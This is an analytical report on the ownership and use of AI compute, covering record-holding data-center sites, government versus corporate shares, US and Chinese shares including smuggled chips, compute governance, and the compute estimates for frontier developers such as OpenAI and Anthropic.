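The record for the largest site has changed hands about once every three months since the summer of 2024. These are the successive leaders in Epoch AI's data:

| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100e |
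|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
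| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |

The lead changed eight times among five owners in under two years, though the exact count is doubtful. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates for these sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and only three of the eight new leaders were ahead by more than that. Prometheus took the lead in February 2026 by 4%. In late November, one version of Epoch AI's list left Prometheus out of the top five, and the next version put it back in fourth place.

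No comparable list exists for the years before 2024, because Epoch AI doubts that its site data include the true leaders. Summit, the leader in 2019, belonged to a US government laboratory. Epoch AI notes that government and academic institutions used to own many of the top machines, and that cloud companies and AI developers now own most. The lead therefore passed from a government to a company between 2019 and August 2024, and companies have held it since.

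The next change may take longer, because Epoch AI's June analysis found no site likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. The candidates after that include Hyperion and a Google site called Goodnight. Since August 2024, the record has grown about 3.3-fold a year, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 5.1. The world's total compute has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, which is within that range, so it isn't clear whether the largest site's share of the total is rising.

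### How Colossus grew

SpaceXAI shows how quickly a company can move up. In 2024, when it was called xAI, it filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. It had doubled the site's compute by February 2025, and that month it began clearing land for Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) traces the second site's growth using satellite images and the filing SpaceX made before selling shares to the public. The first cluster, of about 110,000 Nvidia processors, was running by October 2025. A second cluster of the same size had followed by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more processors by mid-June. The site then had 1.1 million H100e, sixteen months after land clearing began, at an estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion. To get electricity quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border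 in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

Including about 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1, the company had about 1.75 million H100e by late November 2026. That is more than three times its total at the end of 2025, so its share of the world's compute has probably grown a little. Oracle has also expanded fast. Abilene alone grew from about 250,000 H100e to just over a million in the same eleven months, an increase equal to about 70% of Oracle's fleet at the end of 2025.

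### Why Google's own chips matter

According to Epoch AI, about three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, while the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia chips. Without its TPUs, Google would have had about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly as much as Oracle.

The shares of computing power owned by companies such as Microsoft and CoreWeave depend partly on which customers Nvidia chooses to sell chips to. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia supports neoclouds, sometimes by investing in them, so that a few powerful buyers don't dominate the market. Google, which designs its own AI chips, can add compute even if Nvidia would rather sell to someone else.

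Google also seems to pay less for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and received about two million of them, or a little over $6,000 each. It received about as many in 2024, and all its TPUs together amount to almost 4 million H100e, so an average TPU is roughly equivalent to one H100. Nvidia's recent chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 or more and count as about 2.5 H100e, or $12,000 to $16,000 per H100e. This suggests that Google pays about half as much, though the comparison is crude because it leaves out servers, networking and the cost of designing the TPU. SemiAnalysis also says the TPU has a very strong advantage in performance relative to total cost.

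Google still depends on Broadcom and TSMC for its TPUs. One industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI says Google has had to install large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs to fill its data centers. Amazon, with Trainium, is the only other hyperscaler whose own chips make up a large part of its fleet.

Google's rivals can now buy its TPUs. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Google would start selling systems to outside customers, and named Anthropic and Meta as large buyers. Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of one gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts that into roughly 600,000 chips, which would be about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic may not own all of them outright. Broadcom arranged the financing with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and closed a first $35 billion in June, according to CRN's *Broadcom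 Q3 Results*. Epoch AI calls the ownership of the related data center complicated.

These sales will reduce Google's share of new TPUs, but the number of TPUs is rising fast. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 and came to about three million H100e over the six months. Even if Anthropic received a fifth of that, Google would have added about 2.4 million, nearly half of its fleet at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI also estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-center revenue had fallen to 53% by the quarter ending in January 2026. The hyperscalers' combined share of computing power could therefore have stopped rising in 2026 even if Google's own share went up.

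## How much do governments own, and how is ownership spread across countries?

Governments own a small and shrinking share of the world's AI compute. In Pilz and colleagues' data on AI supercomputers, government bodies and universities held about 60% of performance at the start of 2019 and about 15% in March 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The rest belongs to mixed projects, which either have both public and private owners or are private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

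The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. Its five hyperscalers, together with CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, owned about 78% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things.

### How companies overtook governments

Governments lost share even though they were buying far more computing power than before. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for private ones. Over six years, those rates multiply public capacity by 34 and private capacity by 387.

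Governments didn't match what companies were willing to spend. Summit, the government machine that led in 2019, cost about $200 million. Frontier, its successor at Oak Ridge, cost about $600 million and was still the largest AI supercomputer Pilz and colleagues knew of in June 2023. A year later the largest was a Meta machine that cost about $900 million, and by March 2025 it was the $7 billion Colossus. Scientists in many fields used Summit and Frontier. Companies could sell what their machines produced, and Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment paid for better models, which attracted users and then more investment.

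The true public share is probably well below 15%, because public machines are easier to find than private ones. If the researchers had found every public machine, the public share of the world's total would be 15% of the 10–20% that their dataset covers, or 1.5–3%. The figure for early 2025 is between 1.5% and 15%, and most likely towards the lower end, unless intelligence agencies own large unreported machines.

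### The main public machines

The US Department of Energy added an AI machine called Lux at Oak Ridge in 2026. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Lux has over 4,000 AMD GPUs and can perform 20 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, or about 10,100 H100e. Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 H100e in late November 2026, 146 times as many.

Even Lux isn't purely public. AMD is paying part of the cost, and only half of the machine's time goes to the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up scientific discovery. The other half is for paying users. AMD will use some of that half for development and testing, and offer some to partners.

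Some older public machines are probably larger than Lux. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, scored 1.809 exaflops (1.809 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second) on the Top500's test, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System*. That is about eight times Lux's score. If El Capitan were also eight times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, it would have about 83,000 H100e, less than 6% of Colossus 2. This estimate is probably too high, since Lux has newer chips that are better suited to AI.

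All the public machines that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025 had less computing power combined than the first Colossus. The American machines in their dataset had 850,000 H100e, about three-quarters of the total, which implies a world total of at most 1.13 million. Private owners had about 85% of the total when the researchers counted each chip at its best speed. That leaves no more than 170,000 H100e for governments and mixed projects, and Colossus had about 200,000.

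The Department of Energy's plans would narrow the gap somewhat. Its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two more machines: Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and due for delivery in 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000. Solstice would have roughly 250,000 H100e, a sixth of what Colossus 2 already had in November. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will also build two systems, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos using Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform, according to the department's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

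China has the fastest machine on the Top500, but it probably isn't an AI supercomputer. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November (TOP500, 2026). It runs entirely on CPUs, which are conventional processors, rather than AI chips (Associated Press, *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time*, 2026).

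The Chinese state also has a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which aims to expand computing capacity across the country. The target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Because that figure counts 32-bit arithmetic and covers all national capacity, whoever owns it, it is little help in estimating how much AI compute the state owns.

Europe and Japan have strong scientific machines but little AI compute. Germany's JUPITER, Europe's first exascale system, ranked fifth on the Top500 in 2026. Japan's Fugaku ranked seventh in November 2025, and its successor should be running around 2030, according to JST (2025), the Japanese science agency. The AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues found in the European Union, public and private, had a combined 50,000 H100e in March 2025, a quarter as much as Colossus alone. Britain is in a similar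 position.

Several governments have begun to fund domestic AI capacity, often called sovereign compute. Pilz and colleagues name France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and judge most of the projects small compared with the leading American machines. The largest plans are in the Gulf and mix public and private money. Humain, in Saudi Arabia, planned in 2025 to start with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and grow to as much as 500 megawatts over five years. The first phase would have roughly 45,000 H100e, more than four times as many as Lux.

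### Is China's share 5% or 15%?

The United States had about three-quarters of the world's known cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. The two Chinese shares can both be about right because the first covers only known clusters, while the second covers ownership of all AI compute.

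China's 15% share is based on 16-bit performance, and its share of 8-bit performance is lower. Measured in 8-bit performance, the known machines in the United States had 850,000 H100 equivalents in March 2025, those in China had 110,000 and those in the European Union had 50,000. China had 11% of the combined total for these three, and its share of the world total would be slightly lower. Its share presumably falls because many of the chips in its known machines gain less from switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

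The dataset missed nearly all of Google's TPUs, which makes the American share look too small. It also missed Chinese machines, which has the opposite effect. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and domestic production figures instead of a list of known machines. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

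Smuggling explains most of the remaining difference. The 5% figure covers only chips that Chinese customers bought legally, about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is another 660,000 H100e, which would raise China's share to nearly 9%. The low and high ends of the smuggling estimate would put it at about 7% and 13%.

| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
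|---|---|---|---|
| Known machines by location, 16-bit performance | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Known machines by location, H100e | March 2025 | up to 84% | up to 11% |
| All AI compute since 2022, by destination | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute by nationality of owner | end of 2025 | at least 78% | just over 5% |
| The same, with smuggled chips | end of 2025 | – | about 9% |

Location and ownership would differ even if every estimate were perfect. American companies own at least 78% of the compute, but only 72% has gone to the United States, which suggests that they keep some of it abroad. The two figures come from very different methods, so a gap of six percentage points isn't strong evidence, but announced projects also suggest it.

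### An American machine in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati company, was to build it and run it with several American companies. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. Epoch AI's older dataset lists the cluster's country as the United Arab Emirates, its owner as Stargate (OpenAI) and its user as OpenAI.

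This cluster would count as Emirati by location and American by owner, and counting by user could give a third answer. If OpenAI used the chips to serve customers in India, the people who benefited would be Indian. If G42 rented part of the campus to a French developer, the user itself would be French.

The choice could greatly affect national totals. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the second phase of the whole campus, tentatively dated to 2030, would have 20 million H100e, as much as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The plans date from 2025, and the campus may turn out much smaller or later.

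A gigawatt campus planned in France is another mixed case. The expected user is the French developer Mistral, but the money is to come from both France and the Emirates. If "sovereign" means that a country can keep using a machine when its foreign partners object, a count by location doesn't show whether the machine is sovereign, since those partners may own part of it and another country supplies its chips.

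### How China gets its chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the rules. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents, before the US government required a licence for H20 sales in April 2025. The US lifted this restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives this history.

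Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that the pause in Nvidia's official sales had left Huawei as the largest source of new computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Huawei also owns machines. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e, all from Huawei's Ascend chips. That was 5% of the size of Colossus 2 in November 2026.

Because it uses Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's, Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power and money as Colossus 2 for the same rated speed. Its 170 megawatts of IT power support about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. Epoch AI's August estimates for Colossus 2 work out to $32,000 per H100e.

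Huawei can't make up for this by producing more chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Huawei's compute output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's, unless Huawei could get foreign memory.

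Smuggling has been a larger source of chips than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI's median estimate, that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, comes from two calculations. One starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The researchers lower the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raise it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000 H100e.

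The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers inside China, where dealing in these chips isn't illegal, by the volume each one handles. With an allowance for chips that never reach the open market, it gives about 700,000. The two estimates are similar, which is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on investigative journalism and use some of the same cases.

The weakest assumption in this estimate is the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of the diverted compute has been detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs data give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the gap of roughly $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100e. This single route would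 account for a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of total diverted compute, so that estimate seems plausible.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. US rules generally allow this, as long as the customer isn't on a sanctions list and the use isn't prohibited. Neither the ownership figures nor the smuggling estimate includes chips rented abroad, so China uses more AI compute than it owns, though the difference is unknown.

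The balance could also change quickly if the United States allowed more sales. The country has been moving towards licensing exports of the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Those chips would also provide nearly three times the compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. The think tank argues for keeping the controls for this reason.

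### What can a state control without owning it?

A government that owns almost no AI supercomputers can still have a lot of power over them. Depending on the case, that power comes from who made the chips, where they are, or who rents them out.

Export licences depend on who made the chip. The United States can decide whether Abu Dhabi or Inner Mongolia gets Nvidia chips, even though it will own none of them. It can also attach conditions, such as requiring applicants for H200 licences to show that sales to China won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. This power is strongest before delivery, because afterwards the exporting state can mainly threaten to withhold the next chip. That threat is serious at the frontier, where chips soon go out of date, but weaker against somebody who only wants to run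 existing models.

A government's emergency powers over an AI supercomputer depend mostly on where the machine is. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 gave presidents the power to make companies fill government orders first. A government could use a law of this kind to claim time on a private AI supercomputer without buying any chips. On the customs-based estimate, 72% of the world's AI compute is subject to American law in this way. The United Arab Emirates could likewise seize or shut down an American machine in Abu Dhabi, but doing so would risk its supply of chips.

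In ordinary times, a government can pay to use computers it doesn't own. As part of the Solstice agreement, Oracle promised the Department of Energy immediate access to Oracle's Nvidia chips. The public share of ownership therefore understates what public bodies can use. But as a customer, the department would have to outbid companies that earn money from the same chips.

A third way to regulate these machines is through the cloud companies that rent them out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. ChinaTalk argues that without one, the US government can't know how China uses American compute or gets round the existing controls. Such a scheme could cover offshore rental, which export licences for chips largely miss. It would work best on American companies,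 because a cloud company in Malaysia with no American owner would have less reason to comply unless the United States made compliance a condition of buying chips.

### Do few owners make AI easier to regulate?

Pilz and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues for the idea that compute is not only something developers need but also a potential tool for governing AI. The case for this approach, usually called compute governance, starts from the physical nature of the machines. The machine that trains a model covers many hectares, draws as much power as a city and is visible from space, whereas the trained model is a file that anyone can copy in secret. A regulator can count the machine's chips, and a supplier can refuse to deliver more.

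Concentrated ownership makes compute much easier to regulate. A reporting rule that applied to only seven American companies would cover about 78% of the world's compute. If 10,000 owners held the same chips, the regulator would need far more inspectors, and each owner would have a better chance of going unnoticed. Because dozens of small sellers handle smuggled chips, some only a few hundred at a time, researchers can't tell whether the smuggled total is 290,000 H100e or 1.6 million. By contrast, Epoch AI knows CoreWeave's total to within a few percent.

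The counterargument is that a small group of owners can lobby more easily, because they have a great deal of money and a common interest. Seven companies can agree on a position more easily than 10,000. They can also offer to build in one country rather than another, and governments that want sovereign compute are already competing for them. Governments also depend on these companies for their own work. The US Department of Energy, for example, has turned to Oracle for computing power and shares the Lux supercomputer with AMD. A government with no large machine of its own would find it hard to shut down one of theirs.

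Export controls are the best test so far, and they support both sides. The United States imposed them on Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, and tightened them twice, which cost the company billions of dollars in sales. It later loosened them, as Nvidia wanted, but that alone doesn't prove that Nvidia's political weight was the cause. The controls also worked through chip makers rather than chip owners, and there are so few makers that a state could restrict the supply even if ownership were widely spread.

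This weakens the argument that concentrated ownership is necessary for control. Concentrated ownership helps most with monitoring, because a few large companies with public accounts and enormous buildings can't easily hide what they own. It helps much less with a rule that would cost all of them money, because the companies that are easiest for a regulator to find are also the best able to resist it. A regulator who knew every owner would still need to know who was renting the chips.

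## Who uses the machines?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably used more compute than any other frontier developer at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned almost none of the chips it used, while Google DeepMind's parent company owned a quarter of the world's total. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for these two and three other American developers. The estimates cover all the chips available to a developer for research, training and inference, including any that are idle.

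The table sets these estimates beside ownership, in millions of H100e at the end of 2025.

| Company | Owned | Frontier developer | Used by that developer | 90% range for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | no estimate | – | – |
| Amazon | 2.5 | no estimate | – | – |
| Meta | 2.3 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| Oracle | 1.1 | none | – | – |
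| CoreWeave | 0.85 | none | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| OpenAI | almost none | OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Anthropic | almost none | Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |

Developers differ much less in how much compute they use than in how much they own. Google owned nine times as much compute as SpaceXAI, but Google DeepMind used only about two and a half times as much as SpaceXAI did. SpaceXAI used slightly more than it owned, because it also rented some.

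OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is small and probably not meaningful, because their ranges overlap so much. Anthropic's range overlaps with OpenAI's too, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats OpenAI's lead over Anthropic as almost certain, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by then.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

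OpenAI didn't say whether 1.9 gigawatts meant IT power or total facility power, including cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on IT power, because technology companies usually quote that figure and the other reading would leave OpenAI with surprisingly little compute, just over a million H100e. Epoch AI also allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own figure, and its median estimate after these adjustments is 1,950 megawatts.

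They then need to know which chips used that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so the researchers assume that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. By the end of 2025 this gives about 148 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for every 100 of the newer Blackwells. A Hopper chip needs 1,453 watts, including its share of other computing equipment, and counts as one H100e. A Blackwell chip needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. For 248 chips in that ratio:

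Power = 148 × 1,453 + 100 × 2,090 ≈ 424,000 watts, or 0.424 megawatts

Compute = 148 × 1 + 100 × 2.53 = 401 H100e

Compute per megawatt = 401 ÷ 0.424 ≈ 946 H100e

At that rate, 1,950 megawatts would support about 1.84 million H100e. The full model gives 1.74 million, presumably because it also includes some older A100 chips, which do less computation per watt.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a steady rate, it reached about $24.5 billion a year by December 2025. The researchers divide a year-end rate of this kind by typical rental prices and get 1.64 million H100e, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. At the $24.5 billion rate, OpenAI would have been paying about $1.70 an hour for each H100e. That is plausible, since three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025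 and OpenAI had signed some of its contracts earlier, when prices were higher.

The two methods' estimates differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly for that date, whereas the spending method requires converting a year's total into a rate for one day in December.

### The other four developers

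Anthropic hasn't published its capacity. The main evidence is OpenAI's estimate, in a memo to its investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small, so the researchers use a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. They assume that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide about 977. Multiplying the average, 865, by their median of 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

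Site data make the memo's figure for Anthropic believable. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic at the time, and a Mississippi campus with another 200,000 was probably for Anthropic too. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. Its spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but by the memo's figure it had 74% as much power. Cheaper chips may explain part of the gap. Growth late in the year may also explain part of it, because it would raise Anthropic's December power total much more than its annual bill.

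SpaceXAI is the easiest case because it used nearly all of its own machines. The two Colossus sites had 554,000 H100e, and the researchers add about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented chips. (Their methodology page has a slightly higher total, 635,000, which allows a one-in-three chance that part of a second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running.)

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the least certain. Researchers know roughly how many chips the parent companies own, but neither company discloses how many its laboratory gets. For Google, Epoch AI starts with 4.98 million H100e owned, of which about 3.42 million were running, and splits them between Google's cloud business and everything else:

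DeepMind's compute = 3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

Both 0.50s come from Google's finance chief, who said that about half of its machine-learning compute served the cloud business in 2025. The other two numbers are mostly guesswork. The researchers attributed 35% of the cloud half to business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models, because Google seemed to sell less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did. They put DeepMind's share of the internal half at 57%, including research, training and consumer products such as the Gemini chatbot.

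There is some evidence that DeepMind's share was large. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research. That is nearly as much as the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, and Google pays less for its chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute. If that is right and the cloud business took half, only a tenth would be left for consumer chatbots, search, advertising and everything else. That seems too little, so SemiAnalysis and Google's finance chief are probably measuring different things. DeepMind's share of all Google's compute could be from 32% to 67%.

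How Meta divides its computing power between its frontier laboratory and other uses is also uncertain. About 1.72 million of its H100e were running, and the researchers estimate that the laboratory used 52% of them, plus a small amount of rented compute. Most of the remainder ran recommendation systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", but that includes spending unrelated to AI, so the statement doesn't settle the split. Suppose AI accounted for 70% of capital spending and the core business for 51%. If the 30% not spent on AI all belonged to the core business, recommendation systems would get only 21% of capital spending, or 30% of the spending on AI.

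In mid-2025, analysts on a podcast guessed that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta then began hiring heavily for its new laboratory and promised it a lot of compute, so the laboratory's share may have risen by December. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80%, which it calls "vibe-sy".

### When a cloud company runs a developer's model

Microsoft sells its customers access to OpenAI's models, which it runs on its own chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do the same with Anthropic's Claude models. It isn't obvious whether this compute belongs in the developer's total. It runs the developer's model and may earn the developer money, but the developer usually can't redirect it to research.

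Epoch AI follows each company's accounts, so it treats OpenAI and Anthropic differently. Its estimate for OpenAI leaves out the chips Microsoft used for these sales before 2026, because OpenAI received 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the chips. Its estimate for Anthropic includes the compute used for sales through cloud companies, because Anthropic pays for it, records all the revenue as its own and gives the cloud company a cut. The excluded compute could be as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, while the included compute was roughly a tenth of Anthropic's.

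This makes OpenAI's lead look smaller than it would under a consistent rule:

| Treatment of models run by cloud companies | OpenAI (million H100e) | Anthropic (million H100e) | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.74 | 1.19 | 46% |
| Excluded for both | 1.74 | about 1.07 | about 63% |
| Included for both | up to 2.18 | 1.19 | up to 83% |

Excluding this compute for both developers makes more sense when assessing who could keep training frontier models, because OpenAI's researchers can't use a chip while Microsoft is using it to serve its own customers. Including it is better for measuring demand for a developer's models. The case for crediting OpenAI with it has also weakened since April 2026, when OpenAI renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft and gave up its share of the revenue from these sales.

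### The five developers' share of the world total

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide if new chips take one quarter to come into use. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the five had about 47% of them. This figure includes lower estimates for Google's and Meta's laboratories, because a longer delay would also leave those companies with fewer running chips. Without that adjustment, the share would be overstated at 51%.

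So more than half of the world's running AI compute was probably doing something else. Of this, Meta's recommendation systems and other core products account for an estimated 0.8 million H100e, and Google's internal uses outside DeepMind for an estimated 0.7 million. Together, these uses make up nearly a tenth of the world total and include advertising, search, translation and self-driving cars.

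Most of the rest is harder to trace. Epoch AI suggests it goes to smaller developers, to companies running models whose weights anyone can download, and to models for images, video, biology and robotics. Much of this work runs on chips rented from cloud companies. The rest also includes the Chinese developers and whatever Microsoft and Amazon give their own laboratories, which could be a lot. The 38% covers only five developers, so the share of all frontier work must be higher.

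Subtracting this 38% from the hyperscalers' 71% doesn't show how much of the world's compute the hyperscalers keep for other purposes. The 71% is a share of the 20.2 million H100e sold, while the 38% is a share of the 16 million running. Many chips also count towards both figures, such as those that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. The five developers' compute is only 30% of the 20.2 million, though even this compares running chips with sold ones.

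The ranking also depends on whether it compares laboratories or whole companies. OpenAI comes first only among frontier developers. Google as a whole used about 2.3 million H100e for DeepMind and its other internal work, more than OpenAI did. Meta used about 1.8 million, roughly the same as OpenAI.

### Are OpenAI and Anthropic taking over?

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. Its compute grew faster than its power, roughly quadrupling each year while power tripled, because newer chips do more per watt. Anthropic's compute grew nearly sixfold in 2025, from 209,000 H100e, although this compares an estimate based on spending with one based on power. The five developers' combined compute grew about 4.2-fold that year, while worldwide sales of compute roughly tripled. If the cumulative total sold also tripled, the five had about 27% of it at the end of 2024, compared with 38% a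 year later.

No equivalent totals exist for 2026, but spending figures suggest that both companies kept growing quickly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter alone. It also finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

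Spending may overstate the growth in compute, because rental prices have risen. In a deal that began in October 2026, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or around 280,000 H100e. That works out to about $4.50 an hour for each H100e, roughly three times the long-term price of August 2025. (It also means that the largest owner of AI compute now rents some from a much smaller one.)

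The known sites are firmer evidence. New Carlisle and Colossus 1, which both serve Anthropic, together had about 1.1 million H100e in late November 2026. Even without Anthropic's part of Colossus 2, its TPUs and its other compute, those two sites nearly matched its entire fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI's site at Abilene was almost as large as the two combined. SpaceXAI's own use has grown more slowly than its fleet because it now rents out part of it. By mid-2026 its two sites had about 1.4 million H100e, of which about 1.1 million remained for its own work.

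Simple arithmetic shows how far this could go. Epoch AI imagines that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a joint 20% of the world's compute, close to the 18% that the later estimates imply, and that their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold:

Joint share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

At these growth rates, the share would double to 40% in about two and a half years, pass 80% within five, and exceed 100% before the end of the sixth year, so at least one of the rates has to change before then.

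The result depends heavily on those rates. The world's compute grew only 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. If that continued, the two developers' share would double in about 19 months if their compute still grew fourfold a year, but in nearly five years if it grew threefold. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast*, which started from March 2025, projected that the two or three largest developers would reach shares of 15–20%. OpenAI's share was about 11% at the end of 2025.

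Chip supply ultimately limits how fast OpenAI and Anthropic can grow. While other users still have most of the chips, the two developers can grow by outbidding them, even if many of those users have long contracts. Anthropic did this when it rented Colossus 1. Once the two developers have most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the total does. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with no sign of accelerating to meet the two developers' demand.

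The projection could also fail much sooner. Either developer could run short of money, although Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Local opposition to construction may matter more. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed revising its capacity expectations after candidates who favour restrictions on data centers won in the November elections. Google and Meta could also give their own labs more of the chips they already own, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can do.

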